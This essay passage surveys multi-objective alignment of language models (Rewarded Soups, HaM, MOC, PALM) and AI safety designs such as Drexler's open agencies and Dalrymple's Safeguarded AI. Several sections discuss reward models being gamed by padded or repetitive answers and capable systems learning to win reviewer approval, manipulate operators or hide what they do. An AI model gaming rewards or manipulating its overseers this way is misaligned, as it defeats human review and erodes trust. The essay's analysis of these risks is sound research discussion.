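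where π₀(y|x) and π(y|x) are the probabilities of the answer before and after tuning, and β sets the penalty for drifting away from the original model.

This procedure can make a model almost always give an answer that only a modest majority of raters prefer. Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization*, give the example of a user who wants to pay less tax. Advice to evade tax would be helpful but harmful, while advice to move to a low-tax country would be harmless but useless to most people. Suppose 60 percent of raters prefer a cautious answer to a bolder one. The cautious answer's score will be higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the original model gave both answers equally often and β is 0.1, the tuned model gives the cautious one about 98 percent of the time. The other 40 percent of raters have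 almost no influence on what users see. Shapira, Xiong and Singh, in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, call the result of fitting one reward model a "majoritarian compromise".

Developers can also train one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, and tune the language model on a weighted sum of the two scores. This lets them choose the balance deliberately, but every user still gets the same one.

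### Keeping the rewards separate

In *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley argue that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) should not receive its rewards as a single number. They were responding to *Reward is Enough*, in which Silver and three other researchers propose that maximising one reward can produce general intelligence. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that gets a reward for every round pebble it collects and eventually learns to persuade people, invent technologies and build a corporation. This agent reminded Vamplew and colleagues of the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment about an AI that pursues one simple goal with disastrous results. They would add separate rewards for safety, legality and social norms.

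Silver and colleagues reply that one number can represent a weighted combination of objectives. But a weighted sum may never select the best compromise, as with transit plan E. A non-linear rule can select it, but it causes other problems if the designer applies it before the reward reaches the system.

Suppose a robot should deliver as many parcels as possible while finishing each day with a safety score of at least 50. The score can pass 50 at noon and fall below it by evening, so the designer can't calculate the combined reward until the day is over. With one reward a day, the robot learns slowly. It also needs its current safety score to judge whether it can hurry without ending the day below 50, so there is little point in hiding the separate scores from it. If people raise the minimum to 60, the robot has to learn a new way of working.

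Vamplew and colleagues would instead give the system each reward separately, along with a function that measures how useful each combination of results is to the user. The system learns how its actions affect each objective and applies the function itself. It can then adapt quickly when the function changes, and explain a choice by reporting, for example, that turning left took a few seconds longer but halved the risk of a collision.

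Used this way, the design is still a weigh-first method, because somebody writes the function before the system returns a single policy, or way of choosing actions. A critic could fairly object that the system still maximises a single number, just a more complicated one. But in practice, people gain the ability to read the separate scores and replace the function.

Vamplew and colleagues also suggest a weigh-after version, in which the system learns the best policies for many different functions and a person then picks one. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, consider this suitable when people find the function hard to define. They also describe an interactive system by Harland and colleagues that monitors how a user reacts to each action. If the user seems displeased, the system apologises, revises its model of what the user wants and switches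 to another policy.

The result also depends on whether a rule is applied to each day's score or to the average. If the robot's safety score is 20 on half of its days and 80 on the rest, its average of 50 meets the limit, even though it falls short on half of the days. A system that learns from a combined daily reward can only be judged day by day, while one with separate rewards can be judged either way. Someone who cares about accidents will probably want the daily standard.

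### Models that cover a range of trade-offs

Training a separate language model for every possible balance would cost too much. Rewarded Soups, a method that Ramé and colleagues published in 2023, needs only one model per objective. As Mukherjee and colleagues summarise it, a user's weights determine how to average the models' parameters, the numbers that training adjusts:

θ(w) = w₁θ₁ + … + wₖθₖ.

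If a parameter is 0.2 in the helpful model and 0.6 in the harmless one, an average weighted 75 percent towards the helpful model and 25 percent towards the harmless one is 0.3. Averaging the parameters of two language models is not guaranteed to average their behaviour, whereas mixing two radiotherapy plans does mix their doses.

Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, tested a related shortcut. They trained models at six weights between pure harmlessness and pure helpfulness. For a weight in between, they either averaged the two neighbouring models or used the nearest one, then compared its scores with those of a model trained at that exact weight. The average difference was 1.14 for averaging and 1.69 for the nearest model. But at a helpfulness weight of 0.9, the averaged model scored well below the directly trained one on helpfulness. They trained each model only once,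 so chance may explain some of these differences.

HaM, the method of Mukherjee and colleagues, doesn't need weights from anyone. It trains several models at once to be both good and different from each other, by maximising their hypervolume. With two objectives scored from 0 to 1, a model that scores 0.9 and 0.3 covers a rectangle with an area of 0.27, which contains every pair of scores that the model matches or beats. A second model with scores of 0.4 and 0.8 covers 0.32. The two rectangles overlap by 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, so the hypervolume of the pair is

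0.27 + 0.32 − 0.12 = 0.47.

If the second model scored 0.85 and 0.35 instead, its rectangle would overlap almost completely with the first, and the pair would cover only 0.31. With three objectives, the rectangles become boxes.

Mukherjee and colleagues used a method called HaM to train five policies that share most of their parameters. They compared these with five models trained on fixed weights and with Rewards-in-Context, a single model that takes the desired reward scores in its prompt. Across four sets of objectives and three training set-ups, HaM's frontier dominated each rival's in eight of the twelve comparisons. This is the clearest weigh-after design of the group, since a person could read answers from all five models before choosing one. But HaM maximises hypervolume, which favours people who want a balance. If it could offer only one model, it would select one scoring 0.6 and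 0.6 over one scoring 0.9 and 0.3.

MOC (Multi-Objective Control), a single model trained by He and colleagues, reads the user's weights at the start of the prompt. During training, the model receives the weighted sum of the rewards, minus a penalty if its average scores differ too much from the weights. The table gives the results, averaged over two pairs of objectives, humour with helpfulness and harmlessness with helpfulness.

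| Measure | MOC | Rewards-in-Context | Separate models on weighted rewards | Rewarded Soups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume | 12.2 | 8.0 | 7.9 | 7.5 |
| Order of results matches order of weights (1 = always) | 1.00 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Average distance between results | 1.52 | 1.31 | 1.08 | 1.01 |

MOC's frontier is clearly larger on these scores. Its advantage in control is smaller than He and colleagues suggest, because the separate models' results were also all in the right order, and those of Rewarded Soups nearly were. However, the separate models had only five settings to compare, while MOC had eleven. He and colleagues also gave MOC new weights between those it had trained on, and its results still followed the new weights.

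Users may not need weights, since they can already ask in words for a funnier or shorter answer. *MATO* (2026) compares the two approaches on helpfulness and humour. Stating preferences in the prompt produced high scores but a poorly spread frontier, possibly because a single instruction conveys little about how much each preference matters. Methods that trained models for different weights produced more evenly spread results but generally scored lower.

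### What a setting of 70 to 30 means

The weight in the transit example was a price in millions per minute, but a weight on a learned reward has no such meaning because nobody knows what one point of helpfulness is worth. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2026) points out that a user who considers helpfulness three times as important as harmlessness may set the weights to 0.75 and 0.25 and still get behaviour they didn't intend.

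The same numbers also give different instructions to different methods. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ParetoHqD*, object that a weighted sum cannot fully express a trade-off, and represent a preference as a direction leading away from the best possible scores. Here is what a setting of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness does in five methods:

| Method | Effect of the setting |
|---|---|
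| Weighted sum of rewards | one point of helpfulness counts as much as 2.3 points of harmlessness |
| Rewarded Soups | the model takes 70% of each parameter from the helpful model and 30% from the harmless one |
| Rewards-in-Context | the prompt requests the highest helpfulness score and a harmlessness score 60% of the way up its range |
| MOC | training pushes the average scores towards 0.7 and 0.3 |
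| Preference direction | shortfalls from the best scores, as shares of each range, should be in the ratio 3 to 7 |

Rewards-in-Context puts the highest helpfulness score in the prompt at any helpfulness weight from 0.5 to 1, so a user who moves the slider within that range changes only the harmlessness score. MOC penalizes scores that are too high as well as too low. It may therefore treat an improvement in one objective as a departure from the user's wishes, even if the others don't get worse.

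Evenly spaced settings don't always produce evenly spaced behaviour. Kim and colleagues asked models whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun. A model with equal weights on the two objectives gave almost the same answer as one with all its weight on the second. A model with weights of about 0.70 and 0.30 gave an answer unlike those at either end.

Some pairs of objectives, such as helpfulness and correctness, don't need a slider because users don't have to choose between them. Tsoi and Dönmez used a dataset called HelpSteer, in which people had scored answers on several qualities. The more helpful answer was less correct in only 3 percent of the pairs they compared. Tuning improved both qualities at every weight. Even with a weight of 0.1 on helpfulness, its score rose from 0.621 to 0.702, while correctness rose from 0.636 to 0.706. The more helpful answer was less brief in 77 percent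 of pairs, and the models did have to trade helpfulness against brevity.

### Reward models are imperfect judges

The objectives in these language models are themselves models of human judgment, so the system still has to model people even when users set the weights. This matters for the argument that AI systems should avoid modelling humans for safety reasons. It also makes errors harder to check than in an energy model, where people can look up the price of a wind turbine.

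Reward models also make mistakes that tuning can exploit. If raters tended to like longer answers, a language model may learn to pad its answers and get higher helpfulness scores without helping anyone more. Suppose people find two models equally good and both score 0.80 on harmlessness, but one scores 0.70 on helpfulness and the other scores 0.75 because it pads its answers. The padded model dominates the concise one, so the frontier excludes the concise model and users never see it.

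Tsoi and Dönmez found a trade-off that may have been largely an artefact of how the models generated text. They used UltraFeedback, a dataset that GPT-4 had scored. Helpfulness and truthfulness seemed compatible before training, but every tuned model scored lower on truthfulness than the starting model. The tuned models wrote very long answers, nearly all of which repeated the same strings of words. When the researchers prevented repetition during generation, without changing the models, average length fell by more than half and both scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15. A user who saw only the earlier scores would have thought that more helpful models had to be less truthful.

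The experiment can't show whether the new answers were better or whether the reward model just gives repetition lower scores. Tsoi and Dönmez say that settling this would take an independent judge. Their reward model was trained partly on HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, which they also used to tune the models.

Averages can also hide rare harmful answers, a problem similar to that of the robot's unsafe days. One model might score 0.90 for harmlessness on each of 100 prompts. Another might score 0.909 on 99 of them and zero on the last, where it explains how to make a poison. Both average 0.90 and would occupy the same point on the frontier if they were equally helpful. A developer would have to look at the worst answers to tell them apart.

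### Nobody seems to have let users choose

No published study appears to have had people choose from a frontier of language models tuned on learned rewards. In the studies by Mukherjee, He, Kim and Tsoi, the researchers score the results with reward models and set the trade-off weights themselves. Human evaluation would be stronger evidence, as He and colleagues acknowledge.

The closest study is *DimSteer* (2026), in which 16 people each revised texts with a small language model, using both an ordinary chat interface and continuous controls for writing style. The software discovered these controls by analysing the model's internal activity, so they aren't learned measures of helpfulness or harm, and the participants weren't choosing among undominated models. The study provides less evidence about how people use a frontier than even the Longyearbyen study.

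It is therefore unclear whether users can tell the models on a frontier apart, whether they would keep the setting they first chose, or whether they would rather type what they want. A test could let people use several models without seeing the weights, ask them to pick one, and later check whether they still preferred it. Most models in these studies have seven billion parameters or fewer, so results from a test that used similar models might not carry over to larger systems.

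### A few models for many people

A provider can't ask each user to try hundreds of models. Kim and colleagues look for a small portfolio that contains a nearly optimal model for every possible set of weights. If J_w(π) is the weighted reward of model π, minus any penalty for drifting from the original model, then for every w at least one model in the portfolio must satisfy

J_w(π) ≥ (1 − ε) × (the best achievable J_w) − δ,

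where ε and δ set how much loss the provider tolerates.

The PALM algorithm lays out a grid of weights. It trains a model for a point on the grid only if it can't show that an existing model is good enough there. At the end, it drops the models it doesn't need.

| Task | Objectives | Weights in the grid | Models trained or configured | Models kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 2 | 13 | 6–13 | 3 |
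| Safety | 2 | 25 | 8 | 4 |
| Helpful assistant | 3 | 61 | 14 | 6 |
| HelpSteer | 4 | 14,911 | 11–12 | 5 |

In the worst case, PALM's portfolios generally lost less than equally large ones with evenly spaced or random weights, although PALM had to produce more models to find its portfolios. For the last task, Kim and colleagues picked four rewards that overlapped little from a set of 19. When they tested the same portfolios on weightings of all 19, the results were only moderately worse. This is encouraging because most multi-objective learning methods, as Vamplew and colleagues note, are efficient only for a few objectives, usually two to four, while one well-known theory of basic human values has ten values.

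The guarantee covers only people whose preferences fit a weighted sum. Suppose three models score (10, 2), (7, 7) and (2, 10) on two objectives. If a provider keeps only the first and last, the user who loses most is one who weights the objectives equally and gets 6 instead of 7, a loss of 14 percent. A provider that tolerates a 15 percent loss could therefore drop the balanced model. A user who needs at least 5 on both objectives would then have no acceptable model, even though the portfolio meets its guarantee.

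Kim and colleagues mention two uses for a portfolio. Users who can't state their weights could pick from it as a menu of presets. Or a developer who wants to release a single model could inspect a few candidates closely, with human reviewers and attempts to provoke harmful answers. In the second case, the developer uses the frontier to choose, and users still get one balance.

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, survey 70 works on serving people with different values. They complain that researchers often confuse what a model should do about disagreement with whose preferences should count. Whose preferences should set a slider depends largely on who bears the consequences. It makes sense for users to choose how long or funny their answers are, because they are the ones reading them. Harmlessness is different because a dangerous answer can hurt other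 people. Mukherjee and colleagues asked two of HaM's policies about the most effective way to kill someone. One tried to answer and the other avoided the subject, and few people would want the person asking to choose which one replies.

A developer will have to limit the range of settings users can choose. If users may not set harmlessness below 0.4, the developer has settled part of the trade-off before any user sees it. The developer also chooses the reward models, the raters and the scale of the scores. Tsoi and Dönmez warn that the weight that balances helpfulness against harmlessness can also produce less safe answers, and they regard the choice of which trade-offs to offer as a governance question.

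Vamplew and colleagues suggest consulting or polling everyone affected about which policy on the frontier to use, but expect this to be slow and subject to the known problems of voting. Another option is to agree on a rule for combining people's interests. Suppose one model is worth 9, 9 and 2 to three groups, and another is worth 6 to each. The first model has the higher average, 6.7 against 6. The generalised Gini rule gives the worst-off group the largest weight. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the second model ranks higher, with 6 against 5.5.

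Shapira and colleagues describe a portfolio that covers many such rules instead of many weights, so a public body wouldn't have to choose one definition of welfare in advance. In the example, the portfolio could contain both models. The body would still need to know what each group wants, and good data are scarce. PRISM is a collection of human feedback that records people's backgrounds and priorities. Vamplew and colleagues consider it a major step forward, but its conversations are all in English and its participants were online workers.

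*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) describes other designs besides a slider. A model could match the spread of opinion in a population or show a range of reasonable answers to the same question. Shapira and colleagues are working on a method that could support both. It learns many reward functions instead of one, so that if 60 percent of raters prefer the more cautious of two pieces of tax advice, about 60 percent of the functions score it higher. The system could then show the user both answers. Most people would find it easier to compare them than to decide whether harmlessness should have a weight of 0.3 or 0.4.

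## Safeguarded AI and other designs for advanced AI

The reward models behind adjustable language models predict what people will approve of. In 2019 Kumar and Garrabrant, of DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warned against putting such predictions inside very capable systems. They asked safety researchers to put more effort into designs without human models, meaning models of what people want or how they think and behave.

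### Why approval may be weak evidence

They imagine an AGI that designs the mass transit system for a new city. Its developers hope they have solved the safety problems but aren't sure, so they first test it on data from an invented city and then on stranger data. Each time, it returns a sensible-looking design with supporting figures and arguments. The developers must then decide whether to trust it with the real city.

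Kumar and Garrabrant think the decision should depend partly on whether the system models people. What people want on reflection can differ from what looks good to them when they have little time or information. A system that can predict what looks good may find designs that reviewers like but that work badly. If the system models trains and streets but not reviewers, their approval is better evidence that the design is good.

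Suppose half of all designs are good and reviewers accept 90 percent of the good ones. If the system knows nothing about the reviewers, they might accept 10 percent of the bad designs, so 90 percent of accepted designs are good. If it has learned what they overlook, the same reviewers, being just as careful, might accept 60 percent of the bad designs, and then only 60 percent of accepted designs are good.

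Leaving out human models reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. When reviewers reject a design, the developers will probably debug the system and try again, which gives reviewers several chances to accept a bad design by mistake. If reviewers accept 10 percent of bad designs, they have a 41 percent chance of accepting at least one of five. Kumar and Garrabrant call the pressure from these repeated attempts "outer-loop optimisation". They consider it weaker than the pressure inside a system that models people, because that system can search for approval while it is producing a design.

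They also worry about bugs. If someone accidentally reversed the sign of an objective, a puzzle-solving system would only fail at puzzles, but a system meant to satisfy people would work against them. A good psychological model would also help a faulty system manipulate its operators or hide what it was doing.

Kumar and Garrabrant have doubts about their proposal. It is unclear how a system that can prove theorems but knows nothing about human values would give people a better future. Someone would have to turn "a good transit system" into a precise task that doesn't refer to what people want, and precise specifications usually leave out things people care about. A transit system is also for people, so even describing the task reveals something about them. Systems that model people may also perform better. They therefore present their arguments as reasons to explore the proposal, not as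 proof that it is the right approach.

### What a frontier can do without

Kumar and Garrabrant do not discuss Pareto frontiers, so we can only infer how far a frontier meets their concern. A system that computes a frontier of transit plans doesn't need to know the council's weights, because the council weighs the plans afterwards. Its results are also easier to check than a claim that one plan is best. An engineer can recalculate a plan's cost, and anyone who finds a feasible plan that beats one on the list has shown that the list is wrong. If a programmer reverses a sign, the council gets a list of extremely slow plans and can object before construction begins.

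But people still have to specify the objectives, and some objectives require models of human behaviour. Average journey time, for example, depends on where people live, when they travel and whether they would rather drive. A model of commuters is less worrying than a model of the council, since knowing that commuters dislike changing trains would hardly help a system write a misleading report. But a detailed enough model of people would also cover the people who review the plans, so the difference is one of degree.

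Learned scores reintroduce approval as a target more directly, as they do in language models. If the council wanted attractive stations and the analyst trained a model on people's ratings of pictures, the system would optimise for people's predicted approval.

Choosing which options to show can also require a human model. A program can pick a representative subset by comparing the plans' scores, without knowing anything about the council. But to pick the three plans the council will find most useful, it has to predict how the council will react.

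Developers strengthen the pressure to please if they reward the program whenever the council adopts one of its plans. Without anyone intending it, the program might learn that councils decide faster when one plan sits between two extremes, and start building its lists that way. Every plan could be undominated and every figure correct, but the program would have chosen the list to win acceptance.

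If the developers instead revise the program by hand after each rejected list, they create the weaker outer-loop version of the same pressure. They could reduce this pressure by judging the program on results the council's reaction can't affect, such as whether new lines cost what the program predicted or whether an independent search finds good plans it left out.

### Drexler's open agencies

Giving people a menu of options separates the system that proposes them from the people who choose. In *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler suggests dividing up the rest of a project as well. He contrasts this with the traditional picture of a dangerous AI, a single agent that has its own goals, makes plans nobody else can read, and carries them out.

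In an open agency, people give a goal as a prompt to several generative models, which produce different plans. Other models criticise and compare the plans to help people choose one. Separate agents then carry it out in small steps, each with a budget and a schedule, while further systems monitor the results and suggest revisions. Drexler thinks this suits large projects, such as building a factory or developing a drug, better than quick tasks such as driving. He divides the work by role, so one very capable model could fill several roles.

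This design does not require a Pareto frontier. The models might propose ten plans of which nine are dominated, or miss the best one. But with several plans in writing, people can reject one without having to stop an agent that is already pursuing it.

One commenter on the proposal objected that an open agency might be too slow to defeat a hostile AGI. Another replied that AI models could judge whether plans matched users' preferences, so people wouldn't have to approve each decision, and estimated that running enough models to check one another would take 10 to 20 times the hardware. The first commenter had assumed that people were making the decisions and withdrew that part of the objection.

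This makes the agency faster, but it also replaces the human reviewer with a model of human preferences. Separating the roles may still help if the models that propose plans never learn from the evaluator's verdicts, because training on those verdicts would teach them to propose plans the evaluator rates highly, including plans it rates highly by mistake.

### A world model, specifications and proofs

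In 2022 David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, proposed a more specific design called the Open Agency Architecture. Kolly and Segerie describe it in *Davidad’s Bold Plan for Alignment*, a post that he proofread. The design is meant to use powerful AI to end the period in which AI could cause a global catastrophe.

The work starts with a formal model of the world. Language models close to AGI would translate scientific knowledge into precise mathematics, and people would check the result line by line. Where scientists disagree or can't assign a probability, the world model would include several possibilities, and plans would be judged by the worst of them.

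Other language models would help stakeholders state their requirements in the same formal language. Most requirements would be limits, such as not increasing anyone's chance of dying, because the plan aims to prevent catastrophe and leaves most questions of value open. In Dalrymple's example, a limit of 80 decibels protects people's hearing even if whoever sets it knows nothing about music.

Reinforcement learning would then train policies inside the simulated world, and a program would try to prove that they met the requirements. A bargaining solver would calculate each stakeholder's expected utility under each policy and pick a policy. After people had examined that policy with other safety methods, it would run for a limited time, perhaps a week, before they had to renew or replace it.

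Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) later made Dalrymple the director of a programme based on these ideas. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) describes a "gatekeeper" that lets an AI system operate only within agreed limits. The programme would start with narrower tasks, such as balancing an electricity grid. A specification might cap the probability that the AI controller injures someone who would have been unharmed if the controller had done nothing. An AI would search for a proof that the controller stays below the cap and attach a certificate that a much simpler program could check.

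A proof checker gives the kind of independent audit that Kumar and Garrabrant want, because a persuasive presentation can't make an invalid proof valid. But people still have to judge whether the world model is accurate and whether the specification prevents the right harms. The AI systems that help them write the model and the specification are adapted from large pretrained models. Kumar and Garrabrant think training on human text and video makes human models more likely, so Safeguarded AI probably contains them and relies on checks to limit the damage they can do.

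### Bargaining over a power grid

In the annex to Kolly and Segerie's post, Dalrymple writes that the system would compute "a bargaining solution over the Pareto frontier". He doesn't say which bargaining rule it would use, and his roadmap treats the mechanism as still to be worked out. A well-known candidate is the rule the mathematician John Nash published in 1950.

Let uᵢ(x) be the utility that stakeholder i can expect from policy x, and dᵢ the utility they would get if the parties reached no agreement. Among the policies that leave nobody worse off than having no agreement, Nash's rule picks the one that maximises

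(u₁(x) − d₁) × (u₂(x) − d₂) × … × (uₙ(x) − dₙ).

Suppose households and factories have to agree on a policy for running a power grid. Households mainly want few blackouts, and factories want cheap electricity. Policy Q gives households a 90 percent chance of a good year, with a utility of 7.5, and a 10 percent chance of a bad year, with a utility of 2.5, so their expected utility is 7. If the two sides don't agree, the old controller stays in place, which gives each side a utility of 2.

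| Policy | Households' expected utility | Factories' expected utility | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 9 | 3 | 7 × 1 = 7 |
| Q | 7 | 6 | 5 × 4 = 20 |
| R | 4 | 8 | 2 × 6 = 12 |

No policy dominates another, and Nash's rule picks Q. Multiplying the gains favours policies that give both sides something, since the product is zero if either gains nothing. The rule also doesn't require comparing one side's units with the other's. If the factories doubled all their numbers, including their fallback of 2, every product would double and Q would still win. If the solver added the utilities instead, the same doubling would change the winner from Q to R.

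The factories can still influence the result in other ways. If they claimed that Q was worth only 3 to them, Q's product would fall to 5 and R would win. They could also buy their own generators. If this raised the value of their fallback from 2 to 5, P would no longer be acceptable to them, Q would score 5 and R would score 6. The factories would get the policy they prefer because they could more easily do without an agreement.

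With a menu, the two sides would see all three policies and could argue about whether fewer blackouts justify higher prices. The solver computes the same frontier but settles the trade-off itself. Stakeholders make their judgments earlier, when they state their utilities and accept the rule. They may never learn that P and R were possible.

Settling a trade-off with a rule is sometimes worth it, because a menu doesn't help two groups that want different options from it. A rule gives them an answer even if they would never have agreed on a policy. Dalrymple also argues that governments and companies would be more willing to develop AI together if they knew in advance that everyone would gain compared with the status quo. This depends on their believing that the alternative, a race, carries a substantial risk of catastrophe even for the winner.

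His 2024 thesis gives people a larger role. It describes processes in which stakeholders deliberate about acceptable risks and decide whether to deploy a system, while the bargaining solutions are only suggestions (Dalrymple). But a yes-or-no vote on Q gives them less choice than a menu. If the households think Q is unfair, they can reject it and keep the old controller, but they can't pick P unless someone shows it to them.

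### Objections and a change of direction

Kolly and Segerie object that the design replaces the problem of aligning AI with a political negotiation. Someone has to decide whether the stakeholders are countries, companies, religions or generations, who speaks for each, how much each one counts and how to measure its gains. In the grid example, these decisions can change which option wins. If the factories belong to three companies with identical interests and each company counts as a stakeholder, Q scores 5 × 4³ = 320 and R scores 2 × 6³ = 432, so counting the companies separately makes R, which the factories prefer, beat Q.

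Dalrymple concedes that his approach needs a substantive answer to who gets bargaining power, and mentions citizens' assemblies and elected representatives. These could make the choice of stakeholders more legitimate, but would still have to choose a rule and set the fallback.

Other objections concern the technology. Kolly and Segerie worry that the plan depends on many parts all working, and that it needs AI systems so capable that they may already be dangerous. Dalrymple thought that building the world model would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. A later reviewer of Kolly and Segerie's post found that estimate very implausible and doubted that anyone could prove even a robot factory safe. One reply is that the model need not cover all of science, because a policy that passed the checks would be cautious enough to avoid experiments with unknown physics. Proving a factory safe would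 still require an accurate model of many ordinary accidents.

The delay is also a problem because companies might not wait for slower, safer systems. Dalrymple responds with a simple game-theoretic model in which cooperation can become rational. He aims for a development path shorter than 15 years, during which safeguarded systems deliver more than 5 percent of the economic value of unconstrained AI. The programme set out to show, among other things, whether this is achievable.

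One of the post's two authors later praised Dalrymple for building a coalition and securing $74 million over four years, but was troubled by the lack of prototypes. Two years after the post proposed a small demonstration in a video game, nobody had published one. A reader pointed to a new ARIA funding call for such a demonstration, but the author still thought the full plan would probably come too late.

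ARIA has since changed the programme considerably. It had planned a major machine learning effort, Technical Area 2, whose second phase would run from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027, according to ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call*. In late 2025 it moved away from that plan and expanded Technical Area 1, which develops the tools for writing models and specifications and checking proofs. ARIA (2025) explained that the programme needed to have an effect sooner because AI might change society earlier than expected. Work on software gives faster feedback than work on physical systems, and securing critical infrastructure against cyberattacks would itself protect the public from AI.

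The first applications will probably be in cybersecurity and microelectronics, according to an update on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. The second version of the *Safeguarded AI* thesis, by Ammann, names her as programme director, and the programme's team page lists Dalrymple as a technical advisor. By August 2026, its funding page was inviting applications for a small number of projects, with quarterly reviews.

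These changes make the tools more likely to be useful soon, since programmers can already prove some properties of software. They help less with the bargaining part of the design. Technical Area 2 was meant to train the policies that stakeholders could have bargained over, and no one seems to have publicly demonstrated a solver that chooses among verified policies.

### Which choices should an AI hand back?

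An AI system that makes thousands of decisions a day can't ask people about all of them. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, presented at a 2026 conference on fairness and accountability in computing, Wang (2025) argues that the system can't determine from a Pareto frontier which decisions to return to people.

Wang considers choices between incommensurable options, where neither is better but they aren't equally good. In his example, a student of the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre had to choose between joining the Free French and looking after his mother. Suppose the student learns that he could contribute slightly more to the war than he had thought. If the two options had been equally good, this would decide it for him. But he may well remain torn, which suggests that they weren't equally good to begin with.

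A delivery company's routing system might face all of these choices:

| Option 1 | Option 2 | Likely reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Saves £1 in fuel | Avoids a 1-in-1,000 chance of hitting a pedestrian | Option 2, obviously |
| Saves 10 pence | Arrives a minute earlier | Either will do |
| Spares 200 residents from noise at night | Spares 50 schoolchildren from exhaust fumes | A hard choice |

In every row, each option is better on one objective and worse on another, so both are on the frontier. The system therefore can't use the frontier to identify which row needs a person's attention. A weighted sum doesn't help, because it can only rank one option above the other or score them as equal, and can't represent them as incommensurable.

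Wang is right about this, and he acknowledges that a frontier is only meant to remove dominated options. The limitation does little harm when a council or a physician can see the whole frontier and recognise an obvious choice themselves. It matters when a system has to decide whether to ask, because a system that asked whenever more than one option was undominated would ask almost every time. Frontiers tend to be large when there are many objectives.

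Learning from people's past choices may not solve the problem. Someone who goes to Lisbon instead of Barcelona may prefer Lisbon, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have found the choice hard at first and then talked themselves into it. The booking record is the same in each case. Wang accepts that a system could in theory learn to recognise hard choices from enough labelled examples, but doubts that ordinary people can reliably tell hard choices from uncertainty or indifference.

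Even a system that recognised hard choices couldn't always wait for an answer. A self-driving car that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour, and handing control to a passenger mid-manoeuvre could cause an accident. Wang therefore rejects having people step in at every hard choice, and thinks the problem deserves most attention where decisions are slower and less frequent.

### A jury of weights

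Wang suggests giving a system several scoring models with slightly different weights, each representing an acceptable way to balance the objectives. If one option scores highest in every model, the system treats it as preferred. Otherwise, it reports a hard choice. He presents this as a concept and hasn't tested it.

In the transit example, suppose three models value each minute saved at 3, 5 and 7 million. Plan B, which costs 120 million and takes 30 minutes, is best under all three, so the system would not report a hard choice. It would report one if we added a fourth model that values a minute at 10 million, because plan C, which costs 150 million and takes 26 minutes, is best under that model. Making B 5 million cheaper wouldn't change this, just as a small improvement doesn't settle the student's dilemma. If B were 15 million cheaper, it would be best under all four models and the system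 would no longer report a hard choice.

The result depends on which weights count as acceptable, and someone has to decide that. With the first three models, the choice looks easy only because nobody included a higher value for a minute. The range of acceptable weights is also hard to learn from behaviour, for the reasons Wang gives about Lisbon and Barcelona.

The form of the models also matters. Weighted sums never pick plan E, so the first three models would all recommend B, even to a council that preferred E or found it hard to choose between B and E. Models that score unevenly could represent a preference for E, but only if someone thought to include them.

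The jury also has trouble detecting indifference. Suppose someone is indifferent between three apples with four oranges and one apple with seven oranges, so an apple is worth 1.5 oranges to them. A model that values an apple at 1.4 oranges ranks the second bundle higher, and one that uses 1.6 ranks the first higher. Because the models disagree, the system would report a hard choice even though the person doesn't mind either way.

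Some of these errors are tolerable if the aim is to decide when to ask people. Wang distinguishes incommensurability from uncertainty about the right weights, but both can be good reasons to consult people. An unnecessary question about fruit does little harm. False unanimity is more serious, because then nobody hears that there was a choice.

Identifying which trade-offs people would find hard is also in tension with the case against human models, because the system needs information about which trade-offs they consider acceptable, and that is a model of their preferences. A simple range of weights that people can read and change gives a system less to exploit than a detailed prediction of their reactions, but it will also miss more of the hard choices.

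### Choosing a policy instead of each act

People can avoid many of these questions by choosing the policy that a system will follow instead of reviewing its individual decisions. In a study of donor livers that Wang describes, researchers simulated hundreds of allocation policies and plotted their effects on deaths, regional differences in access and transport distance. They left the choice among the undominated policies to policymakers. Once policymakers choose one, a computer can rank the patients for each liver immediately, as it does for lungs using the committee's weights.

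The same approach could work for self-driving cars. Engineers could simulate several driving policies over millions of kilometres and show a regulator how each affects injuries to passengers, injuries to pedestrians and journey times. The regulator would have months to consider a trade-off that a car has to make in a fraction of a second. The choice may still be hard, but people can change their minds about it.

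Wang argues that current AI systems can't resolve hard choices themselves, because that requires changing one's own priorities through reflection, and people still control how these systems change their objectives. He isn't sure that anyone should give them this ability. A system that revised its objectives might move away from what people want, and perhaps only people should make some trade-offs. Letting people choose the policy leaves those trade-offs to them.

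Like the lung formula, however, a policy can't take account of facts its designers left out. Dalrymple proposes monitoring whether incoming data still fit the world model, and switching to a more cautious backup policy when a safety check fails. This could catch a broken sensor or an unexpected storm. It wouldn't catch a case in which anyone who knew the people involved would have made an exception, even though the model was accurate and the policy worked as intended.
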